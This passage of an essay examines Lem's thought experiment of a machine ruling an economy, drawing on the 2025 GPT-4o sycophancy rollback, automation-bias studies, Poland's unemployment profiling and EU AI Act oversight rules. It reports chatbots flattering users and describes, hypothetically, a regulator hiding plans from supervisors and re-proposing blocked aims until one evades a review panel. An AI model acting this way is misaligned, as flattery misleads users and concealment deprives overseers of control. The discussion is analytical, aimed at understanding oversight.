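A commercial system produced a clearer case in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

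Nobody at OpenAI had intended to make the model flatter people. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lem's two genes are similar, since each is harmless without the other.

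OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions. With a larger trial, the company would probably have made the same mistake and been more confident in it, because the trial would still have measured approval, which flattery increases. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

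People noticed this harm within days because flattery is visible in ordinary conversation, and restoring the old model took about 24 hours. The harm in Lem's example would last much longer. If everyone stopped taking both drugs when one person in 16 had the harmful combination, and no one with the combination had children, one person in 25 would still have it in the next generation.

The incentive to flatter remained after the update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, though this figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases.

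In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 percent more "in the right" than those who did not, and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Across their experiments, participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study of 482 adults in which disagreement from a chatbot did not significantly reduce people's confidence in their choices, but did make them less interested in using AI for similar conversations. A company that trained its chatbot to bring users back could therefore reward agreement without intending to.

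User ratings can also hide the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might give users false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

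Conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs also received above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. Training on such ratings would discourage harm that people notice but could reinforce unnoticed harm.

This evidence is limited because users chose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of harmful ones, so a bias in users' ratings does not automatically pass into the finished chatbot.

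Some newer results are more encouraging. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a test in which researchers in Würzburg gave chatbots 192 questions, each with someone justifying their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. The chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine out of ten cases, although some agreed with the user in morally grey ones. Each exchange was a single question and answer, and the models were at least a year old. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* reports that four researchers found separate internal representations of flattery, compliant agreement and well-founded agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the other two. Engineers can work on sycophancy this way because they know what to look for, whereas nobody in Lem's example is looking for the genes.

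### Testing the reductio

Lem calls his example a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an idea by showing that it leads to absurd results. He argues that no rules in the machine's program can anticipate every harm, from short tails to "the general increase in idiocy". But the example shows only that a supreme regulator *could* cause such harms. How strongly it counts against building one depends on how many harms people could catch by other means and whether human governments do any better.

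The builders could give the machine a causal model, a description of what produces what. The machine could then test a policy before adopting it, for instance by offering the tooth drug in randomly chosen towns and comparing their birth rates with those of other towns. Such a trial would quickly show if a correlation was really due to wealth. In Lem's case, it would eventually confirm that the drug lowers births, giving the advisory body evidence from people instead of animals. But it would not reveal a harm that nobody measured, unless the model also covered the genes.

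Introducing policies in stages would catch harms that are common, quick to appear and easy to see. If one child in six had a tail, a trial that followed 20 births would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. A mutation in egg or sperm cells first affects the next generation, so the trial might also have to last decades.

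Carroll and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not require anyone to list every harm in advance. They use past data to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, compare this with how preferences would change if items were chosen at random, and treat a large difference as a warning. In their simulation, the recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35 percent worse on this measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 percent worse than one penalised for causing such differences. Under a similar rule, an economic regulator would need special permission for any policy that changed people a great deal. The rule might have stopped a policy that made people less intelligent, but it could also have stopped one that taught everyone to read. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some safe policies. The method also depends on predicting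 the relevant kind of change, so a prediction that left out genes would not have helped in the case of the tooth drug.

Human governments also act on correlations without knowing all the consequences, and people caused the thalidomide disaster without a machine. If ignorance of remote effects disqualified a regulator, it would also disqualify every finance ministry. Lem needs another reason to think the machine would be worse.

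Lem's own example has only one economic ruler, a point he does not develop. Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide, so the United States escaped most of the harm. If a single regulator promoted the same drug everywhere, no country or region would be left to check its mistakes or show what would have happened without the drug. This is a good argument against giving one regulator so much power, but it applies equally to a regulator that people understand.

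Unlike Lem's machine, the AI agents in several security incidents in 2026 reasoned explicitly in writing about what they were trying to achieve and how to achieve it. People who monitor such agents may be able to read a harmful plan before the agents carry it out, although an agent that can reason about its aims may also be able to hide them. The machine that promotes the tooth drug has no harmful plan for monitors to find. A regulator built from today's agents could cause both deliberate and unintended harm, because it might plan to lower the birth rate, hide that plan from its supervisors, and still have no information about what the drug was doing to people's genes.

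## Why human oversight of such a machine may exist only in name

Lem gives the machine that rules the economy an advisory body with a safety brake, but he argues in only a few sentences that these would not be enough. He describes nominal oversight, in which people formally supervise a machine but rarely detect or change a wrong decision. He offers no evidence that reviewers would behave this way, but researchers have since studied many people in similar jobs.

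### Four weaknesses of the safety brake

Lem thinks the human reviewers will usually not know whether to halt the machine. If they halt it often to be safe, he thinks regulation becomes "rather illusory" and society falls into chaos. It is also unclear whose interests the reviewers represent. After they have halted the machine two or three times, it will probably find a less direct way to reach the same result.

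The reviewers' job is hard when harmful plans are rare, because they can judge most plans correctly and still be wrong about most of the plans they stop. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewers stop 6 of the 10 and wrongly stop 10 percent of the other 990. They have judged almost 90 percent of all the plans correctly, but 99 of the 105 plans they stopped were harmless, and 4 harmful plans have gone through.

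They could become more cautious or less. Suppose they give each plan a score for how suspicious it looks, and halt every plan above some threshold. Harmful plans tend to score higher, but the scores of harmful and harmless plans overlap. If each set of scores follows a bell curve of the same width, moving the threshold has roughly these effects:

| Threshold for halting a plan | Harmful plans stopped (of 10) | Harmless plans stopped (of 990) | Harmful plans that pass |
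|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Medium | 6 | 99 | 4 |
| Low | 9 | 396 | 1 |

With the low threshold, the panel blocks four plans in ten and the machine hardly regulates anything, while with the high one the panel does little. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the reviewers need better information about the plans.

The table also depends on agreement about which ten plans are harmful. Closing a night shift may look harmful to a panel of trade unionists and sensible to a panel of owners. Lem gives the example of an advisory body in the United States of his day, which he says would have blocked free health care and a pension system. He casts President Kennedy as the black box whose proposal the brake had stopped. The example is loose, because Americans had had public pensions since the 1930s, and in 1965, a year after the book appeared,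 Congress passed Medicare, public health insurance for the elderly. But a brake can block benefits as well as harms, and whoever chooses the reviewers has a large influence on which it blocks.

A machine can also get a blocked aim past the panel by proposing it repeatedly in different forms. Suppose it proposes five, and the panel has an independent 60 percent chance of catching each. The chance of catching all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92 percent. To reduce that to 10 percent, the panel would have to catch each form about 98 percent of the time.

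Real attempts would not be independent, because reviewers who had just vetoed one plan to lower the birth rate would look harder at the next. But even if their chance of catching each successive form rose from 60 percent to 70, 80, 90 and then 95, there would still be a 71 percent chance that at least one of the five would pass. A machine that drops blocked plans and keeps searching will end up with plans whose harm the panel cannot recognise, even if it never tries to deceive the panel.

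### How people respond to a machine's advice

Reviewers may not judge each plan on its merits, because many people give a machine's recommendation more weight than it deserves, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students do a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It was usually right, but only the instruments were always right. Students with the computer responded to 59 percent of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97 percent of the same problems. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

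Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

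Nearly a quarter of those suggestions were wrong. A good machine would make errors much less often, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, which is also the rate of harmful plans in the example above.

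Newer experiments with language models have found similar problems. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, while those with unaltered advice scored 85 percent. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but errors in the advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken it.

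An advisory body might also halt too few plans if it had to produce an alternative to each one it halted. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more inclined to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

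Scepticism towards the machine would not have saved Lem's panel from the tooth-decay drug, however. The scientists already trusted their own animal tests over the machine's correct report. They lacked information about the baldness remedy, which more suspicion would not have supplied.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland, Lem's own country, later provided a well-documented case. In 2014 its government introduced a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information, such as age, gender and disability, and gave each a score from 0 to 8. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first profile, for people who needed little help, 65 percent were in the second, and 33 percent were in the third, for those with the most serious difficulties.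 People in the third profile could get very little help. *E-government in the welfare state*, by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reports that 38 percent of job centres offered them no programme at all.

The computer was supposed only to advise a clerk, who would make the final decision. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 case in 100. Most of them lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Clerks took personal responsibility for the result if they overrode the computer, but could blame it if they clicked "accept". The Panoptykon Foundation adds that clerks could change a profile only in exceptional circumstances, and that even they did not know exactly what criteria produced it.

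A low override rate does not prove that oversight failed, since the computer might have been right 99 times in 100. But in an official evaluation reported by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of the job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The system's list of reasons for unemployment had no entry for homelessness or time in prison. If only 5 percent of the profiles were wrong and clerks changed 1 percent of all profiles, they left at least four fifths of the wrong ones uncorrected.

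The statistic may understate the clerks' influence. Niklas found that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks had to match each person's account of their main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed answers, so they could in principle steer the score without overriding it. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology shaped how clerks supervised it, so automation bias is only part of the explanation.

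This system was much simpler than the economic ruler, and a clerk who had the scoring rules could have done its calculation by hand. Lem expected supervisors to fail because nobody could understand the machine, but in Poland they failed because they had too little time, they feared blame and the rules were withheld.

The unemployed knew most about whether their profiles were wrong, but they had no right of appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They could ask for a new profile only if their circumstances had changed. In a report based on statistics from 100 job centres and on interviews, the Panoptykon Foundation called for a right of appeal.

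In the end, institutions outside the job centres stopped the system. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. This outside oversight did work, but it took about five years, and the court objected to the legal procedure, not to any wrong profile.

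### Laws that require a human reviewer

Many governments try to reduce the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some state that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and gives the vendor and the agency someone else to blame.

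Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his point that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review. The same would be true of Lem's panel. Ten full-time reviewers handling 1,000 plans a week would have 24 minutes per plan if one person read each plan, or eight minutes if three people did. Testing the tooth drug on animals would take far longer than either.

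A ban on *solely* automated decisions also gives an agency a reason to add a person who approves everything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has imposed such a ban since 2018. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a reviewer accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it. It says organisations should treat a system as automated wherever staff rely heavily on its advice. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

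Reviewers may also lack the power to restrain the machine, which Lem's advisory body at least had. EDPS gives the example of the English exam regulator's advisory group in 2020, which could not alter how the regulator applied its grading algorithm.

The most ambitious of these laws is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring and dismissal, credit scoring and public benefits. A machine that ran an entire economy is not on the list, but much of its work would be. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

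- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The last item closely resembles Lem's safety brake. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently accepts 40 percent of false matches, both will accept the same false match only 16 percent of the time, but the second person adds little if both defer to the computer.

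These duties address several of the problems in the Polish case, especially lack of authority, but they include no standard for how many errors the overseers must catch. A company could train its staff, give them a stop button and warn them about automation bias without finding out whether they notice wrong decisions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should require continuous and rigorous assessment of how well human control works, because failed oversight could leave people worse off than before.

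The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Until then, nobody will have much evidence about whether Article 14 works.

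### When reviewers do catch errors

Much of this evidence comes from people who had little time, little information beyond the machine's advice, or little authority to reject it. Defenders of human oversight can reasonably reply that it has failed because organisations set it up badly. On this view, reviewers can do the job if they have enough time, their own sources of information and the authority to overrule the machine, and if someone measures how often they are wrong.

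A fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports them. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical error made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the system's recommendation. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The Polish clerks met the people they were profiling, but had less time and more reason to fear a challenge, so information alone may not be enough.

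Experiments support some of the other conditions. In a later version of the flying task, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that participants made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Fear of supervisors had the opposite effect on the Polish clerks, which suggests that what people have to answer for matters a great deal. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance on an AI system with measures such as making people decide for themselves before they saw its answer. Participants liked the most effective measures least, so an organisation that went by its staff's preferences might remove them.

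The best large-scale evidence comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. A trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, then sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The AI-supported method detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 for the standard method, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent less reading work. Results reported in January 2026 showed that doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening might have missed many of these cancers.

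The trial compared two complete procedures, so it does not show how often the radiologists corrected the AI system. But its results show that people and a machine can work well together on a narrow task with a clear measure of success. Missed cancers usually become apparent within a few years and are counted, whereas the harm from the tooth drug would appear a generation later, when nobody would be tracking it.

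It also matters whether the reviewers have information the machine lacks. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. An advisory body would therefore be most useful on questions such as whether people would accept a plan, and least useful if it second-guessed the machine's forecasts.

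Better information could change the earlier calculation considerably. If the panel caught 9 of the 10 harmful plans and wrongly stopped only 1 percent of the others, it would halt about 19 plans, roughly half of them correctly, which would make it a workable check. Investigating would slow the machine down, so a government might let it carry out easily reversible plans at once and hold back the rest for review. But promoting a toothpaste ingredient or a dental drug would probably look reversible, and so would go ahead without review.

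The government could test its panel the way airports test security staff, whose software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether they notice. It could hide 50 known harmful plans among the real ones. If the panel stopped 30 of them, its true rate for plans of that kind would probably be between about 45 and 75 percent. The test would also make harmful plans less rare, which should help the reviewers stay alert. But the government could plant only harms that somebody had already thought of, so a panel that caught all 50 might still approve the tooth drug.

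## Secrecy, consent and what Lem proposed instead

Even if the advisory body caught every harmful plan and the economic ruler kept the country prosperous, Lem would not want the machine to rule. People can object to the methods that made them prosperous, and they can change their minds about what they want.

### Stability by force

Lem accepts that a machine could in principle regulate any complex system, but only by choosing among the states the system allows. Evolution can make animals larger or more agile, he writes, but cannot make a whale as agile as a flea. Similarly, a regulator cannot suspend the laws of a capitalist economy, which tends to swing between booms and slumps. The regulator might calculate that the swings would stop if the state nationalised industry or the owners gave up half their profits, but the owners would certainly object.

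If private ownership is untouchable, the regulator has fewer responses left, and force may be the only one that still keeps the system stable. Lem compares the result to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps. He thinks tyranny, absolutism and fascism arose this way. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* connects the passage with Lem's life under the German occupation and then under communism. The communist authorities penalised a scientific newsletter he wrote for because he had criticised Lysenkoism, the officially approved account of evolution.

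The argument shows that force is tempting, but not that it is unavoidable, because a society can instead tolerate some instability, as most capitalist countries do with recessions. A regulator needs force only if its owners insist on more stability than the permitted measures can provide.

### Why a regulator might prefer secrecy

Lem next argues that, for regulation to work, each part of a system needs only the information required for its own job. That is enough for a liver cell, but people want to know about the whole society they live in. He concludes that a ruling machine tends towards cryptocracy, or government in secret.

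Publishing the plan to put a fertility drug in the water supply would have created a new disturbance for the machine to deal with. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test that fits this case, holding that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle is incompatible with being made public.

But some policies work better in the open. Until February 1994, the American central bank did not announce changes in its interest-rate target on the day it made them. Central banks have since become much more open, partly because firms that expect 2 percent inflation tend to set prices and wages to match, which helps to bring it about. A tax office that audits at random can also publish its rule and keep only the selected names secret. Lem's claim therefore holds only for policies that depend on people not reacting to them. A regulator that learned from results alone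 would have no reason to avoid such policies, so a law would have to forbid them.

### When people's goals change

A regulator's goals would at first match those of the society that designed it. Lem expects them to diverge, because a society does not exist only to survive, and its aims change over time. One generation might want to explore space and another to redesign the human body. A vote to install the machine would not settle the question for people born afterwards.

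Letting people reset the goals every few years would help, but the regulator would have influenced what they wanted in the meantime. They also might discover a goal only after seeing what they had lost under the old one.

Lem adds that societies are freer than living organisms, because they can replace their whole system suddenly. That makes the builders' choice harder, since a machine built to preserve the existing system would treat a popular movement to replace it as a disturbance. But if the builders also allowed the machine to change the system, it could do so against people's wishes.

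### *Dialogues* and the planned economy

Lem had worked out much of this in *Dialogues* (1957), where Hylas and Philonous, characters he borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley, discuss cybernetics and, in the seventh dialogue, society. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, identifies delayed reaction as their first tool of analysis.

Philonous's example is an autopilot that corrects for gusts of wind a little too late. If the gusts come at the wrong interval, each correction adds to the next deviation and the aircraft swings from side to side. He explains booms and slumps similarly. Manufacturers respond to high demand, but by the time their goods arrive, the market is full, so they lay off workers, who then buy less.

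He finds the same fault in central planning. As more decisions move to the top, the planners get more information than they can absorb. They resemble an organism without reflexes, which would have to control its heartbeat and breathing consciously and could do nothing else. Reports from the factories are also slow to reach the centre, and orders are slow to come back.

A small calculation shows what delay can do. Suppose a country has been short of 10 tonnes of steel every month. A ministry then begins to correct monthly output by the full shortfall in its latest report:

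next month's shortfall = this month's shortfall − reported shortfall

If the report is up to date, the shortfall disappears in a month. If it is one month old, the country swings between a shortfall of 10 tonnes and a surplus of 10 forever. If it is two months old, a surplus of 20 follows, then a shortfall of 40, then a surplus of 70. The ministry could reduce these swings by correcting only half of each reported shortfall, but ending the shortage would then take longer.

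For the second edition, Lem added the essay "Applied Cybernetics: An Example from Sociology". It describes a plan that demands more than factories can produce, so personal connections decide which parts of it managers carry out. The managers compete for materials much as firms do in a market, but illegally. Lem argues that these informal groups make the economy unpredictable and leave the central authority without a true picture of it, even though they seem to keep it going. Decades later, in *Lem at Amazon*, he said that the book dealt with the collapse of the communist command economy and contained many prophecies that had come true.

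A fast computer could shorten the delays, which was one aim of Chile's Project Cybersyn in the early 1970s, but it would not by itself stop managers from lying. If a manager who reports spare steel will receive less next time, he has a reason to hide it, whether a ministry or a machine reads the report. People governed by a secretive regulator might therefore hide information from it too.

Some critics treat the first six dialogues as a smokescreen for this attack on the socialist economy. Majewski finds that reading too narrow, and the book is certainly more hopeful than a pamphlet against planning. In the preface to the second edition, quoted in Penguin's *Dialogues* (2021), Lem recalled his "almost limitless cognitive optimism" on discovering cybernetics. Philonous thinks that people can eventually design a good society scientifically. They would first choose the freedoms they wanted,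 which is not a scientific question. They would then use a future "cybernetic sociology" to work out whether a society with those freedoms could exist and remain stable without force.

Lem already saw a difficulty with this in 1957. In the eighth dialogue, he points out that repression makes a society simpler by reducing what individuals can do, while freedom makes it harder to predict. By the time of *Summa Technologiae*, he no longer thought good design could guarantee lasting agreement between a regulator and its society.

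### Cybernetic sociology

In *Summa*, Lem proposes using the machines for research instead. His cybernetic sociologist would study how a society's rules keep it stable. An anthropologist might ask what an initiation rite means to the people who perform it, but the sociologist would mostly ask how much the rite restricts what individuals can do and how much stability it adds.

Lem suspects that most societies have restricted their members far more than stability required. He thinks there must be a best level of rules for a given society, but people would have to choose what "best" means. Too many factors are involved for anyone to write a final formula, so researchers would build more and more complex models, with black boxes as their "experimental training ground". Machines could also solve particular economic or administrative problems, while people still made the decisions and planned the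 action.

Majewski judges that the discipline never came into being. Attempts to apply cybernetics to society soon failed, and he says they turned its precise terms into blurry metaphors. His example is Józef Kossecki, a Polish author who calculated each country's percentage share of the "control factors" in world politics in successive historical periods.

Majewski shows that Wiener had expected observers to cause trouble in the study of society. Physics succeeds where the observer hardly affects what he observes, but an anthropologist who asks a community about its customs may change them. Experiments on a simulated society avoid this problem because they disturb no real people, but the experimenter must then show that the simulated people behave like real ones.

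### Testing policies on artificial people

Governments already use models that anyone with the necessary training can check. EUROMOD, for example, applies tax and benefit rules to data on real households across the European Union. If a country pays €50 a month for each of 2 million children, the cost is €1.2 billion a year. The simplest calculations of this kind leave out how people change their behaviour in response to a policy.

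AI agents can simulate how people respond to a policy. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated workers who gathered materials, traded and built houses, while another program set their taxes. The workers and the program both learned by trial and error, and some workers learned to lower their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The program's taxes scored 16 percent better than those from a leading economic formula.

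The score was equality multiplied by total output. If one policy produces an output of 1,000 with an equality of 0.6, and another produces 900 with 0.7, the second scores higher, 630 to 600. A government that cared only about output would choose the first. The simulation cannot determine which measure is right, so Lem's division of labour still applies here.

Language models can imitate people in more detail. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which answered a social survey as that person. The models matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 percent of their own answers, so the models were about 85 percent (69/81) as accurate as the people they imitated.

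Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear match, but tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. A government could use such a tool to choose which of several messages to test first, but the tool's estimate of how many people a message would persuade might be too high.

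A simulation can also match the averages and still imitate people poorly. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's versions of American survey respondents came close to the real averages but varied too little. This is a serious fault in a model of society, because a few unusual people may find the loophole in a new law. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations built on language models and concluded that many researchers had judged them largely by whether the behaviour looked believable.

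None of these studies tested whether artificial people can predict how a real society will respond to a new policy over several years. Researchers could find out by recording forecasts before governments act and scoring them afterwards. Until they have done this many times, a simulation is better evidence that a policy might go wrong in a certain way than that it will work.

### Advice that decides in practice

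Lem's alternative also depends on people being able to reject the advice. Suppose a machine compares 10,000 policies and shows a cabinet the best three. Choosing one policy out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of selection, and choosing one out of three takes about 1.6 bits. The machine has therefore done 88 percent of the selecting, though the ministers make the final decision.

This need not matter if the machine applied criteria that the ministers had set. But if nobody can check whether it did, the ministers may believe they are in charge, but they are in much the same position as the advisory body.

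A case from 2020 shows why it matters whether outside experts can check a model. On 16 March Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a simulation in which about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody did anything to slow it. A week later the government ordered a lockdown. The simulation influenced that decision, though other evidence also supported it, and no minister could have checked the thousands of lines of code. The team later released a cleaned-up version of the code, and Stephen Eglen, a scientist outside the team, ran it and obtained matching results. His check confirmed the calculation but did not test the assumptions, which other epidemiologists could read and dispute.

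People could therefore keep control of decisions even if they did not understand the model themselves, provided that independent experts did. No one understands a black box in Lem's sense, so there could be no such experts. Governments could commission rival black boxes and compare their forecasts, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

### Are good results enough?

The Irish philosopher John Danaher put the objection to opaque rule in a more exact form in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy, a term he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, means government by computer algorithms. It is broader than Lem's electrocracy, because it also covers systems that only guide or limit what people do. His argument is roughly this:

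1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher distinguishes hiddenness, when people do not know what data a system collects or how it is used, from opacity, when they cannot follow the reasons for its decisions. Lem's cryptocracy mainly involves hiddenness. The tooth-decay drug is closer to opacity, because the economic ruler reports the correlation to its advisory body, but nobody can see what is wrong with promoting the drug. Danaher is more worried about opacity, which a law on publication would not fix. He considers remedies such as human review and enhancing people's abilities, but doubts that they will be enough.

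Opponents can reject the first premise. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that a political procedure is justified entirely by its results. On this view, an opaque machine that governed better than a parliament would have the better claim to govern. Alex John London (2019) argues more narrowly that in medicine, careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

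The comparison with aspirin works for tasks that have an agreed measure of success. Patients mostly agree that they want less pain, trials can measure it, and anyone can refuse the tablet. People have no such agreement about how much unemployment to accept for lower prices, and nobody can opt out of a national economy. They would have to settle political questions like this before they could say that the machine had governed well.

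Explanations can also improve results. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 2,000 of 100,000 benefit claims, and nobody can appeal successfully against it. Clerks who give reasons wrongly refuse 5,000 out of the same number, but if those reasons allow 80 percent of the people wrongly refused to appeal successfully, only 1,000 wrong refusals remain. The clerks do better whenever appeals correct more than 60 percent of their mistakes. So even someone who cares only about results should want to know how many errors an explanation would help to correct.

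### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives individuals a limited right of this kind. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a listed high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

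The article does not entitle anyone to see the system's inner workings or to have the decision reversed. It also allows exceptions under EU or national law, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The article may have little effect before December 2027 because the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed.

A ruling under the older General Data Protection Regulation suggests what a useful explanation might contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a complicated formula would not sufficiently explain the decision. The company that assessed her could instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. It could do this, for example, by running the system again with a higher income, even if nobody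 understood the system's internal calculations.

Such an answer would help a person correct an error or meet a requirement, but it would not explain why the lender had chosen that requirement or whether society should allow it. Many of the economic ruler's measures, such as encouraging late marriage through the tax system or promoting a dental drug, would involve no individual decision to ask about. Article 86 also excludes systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, including the water supply.

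## Project Cybersyn and the management of Chile's economy

Seven years after *Summa Technologiae* appeared, the government of Chile began building Project Cybersyn, a computer system to help it run the state-owned part of the economy. Its main designer was Stafford Beer, who had planned the cybernetic steel mill that Lem criticised. The name Cybersyn combines "cybernetics" and "synergy". According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), by the historian of technology Eden Medina, work lasted from November 1971 until the military coup of 11 September 1973, and the system was never completed.

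### How Beer came to Chile

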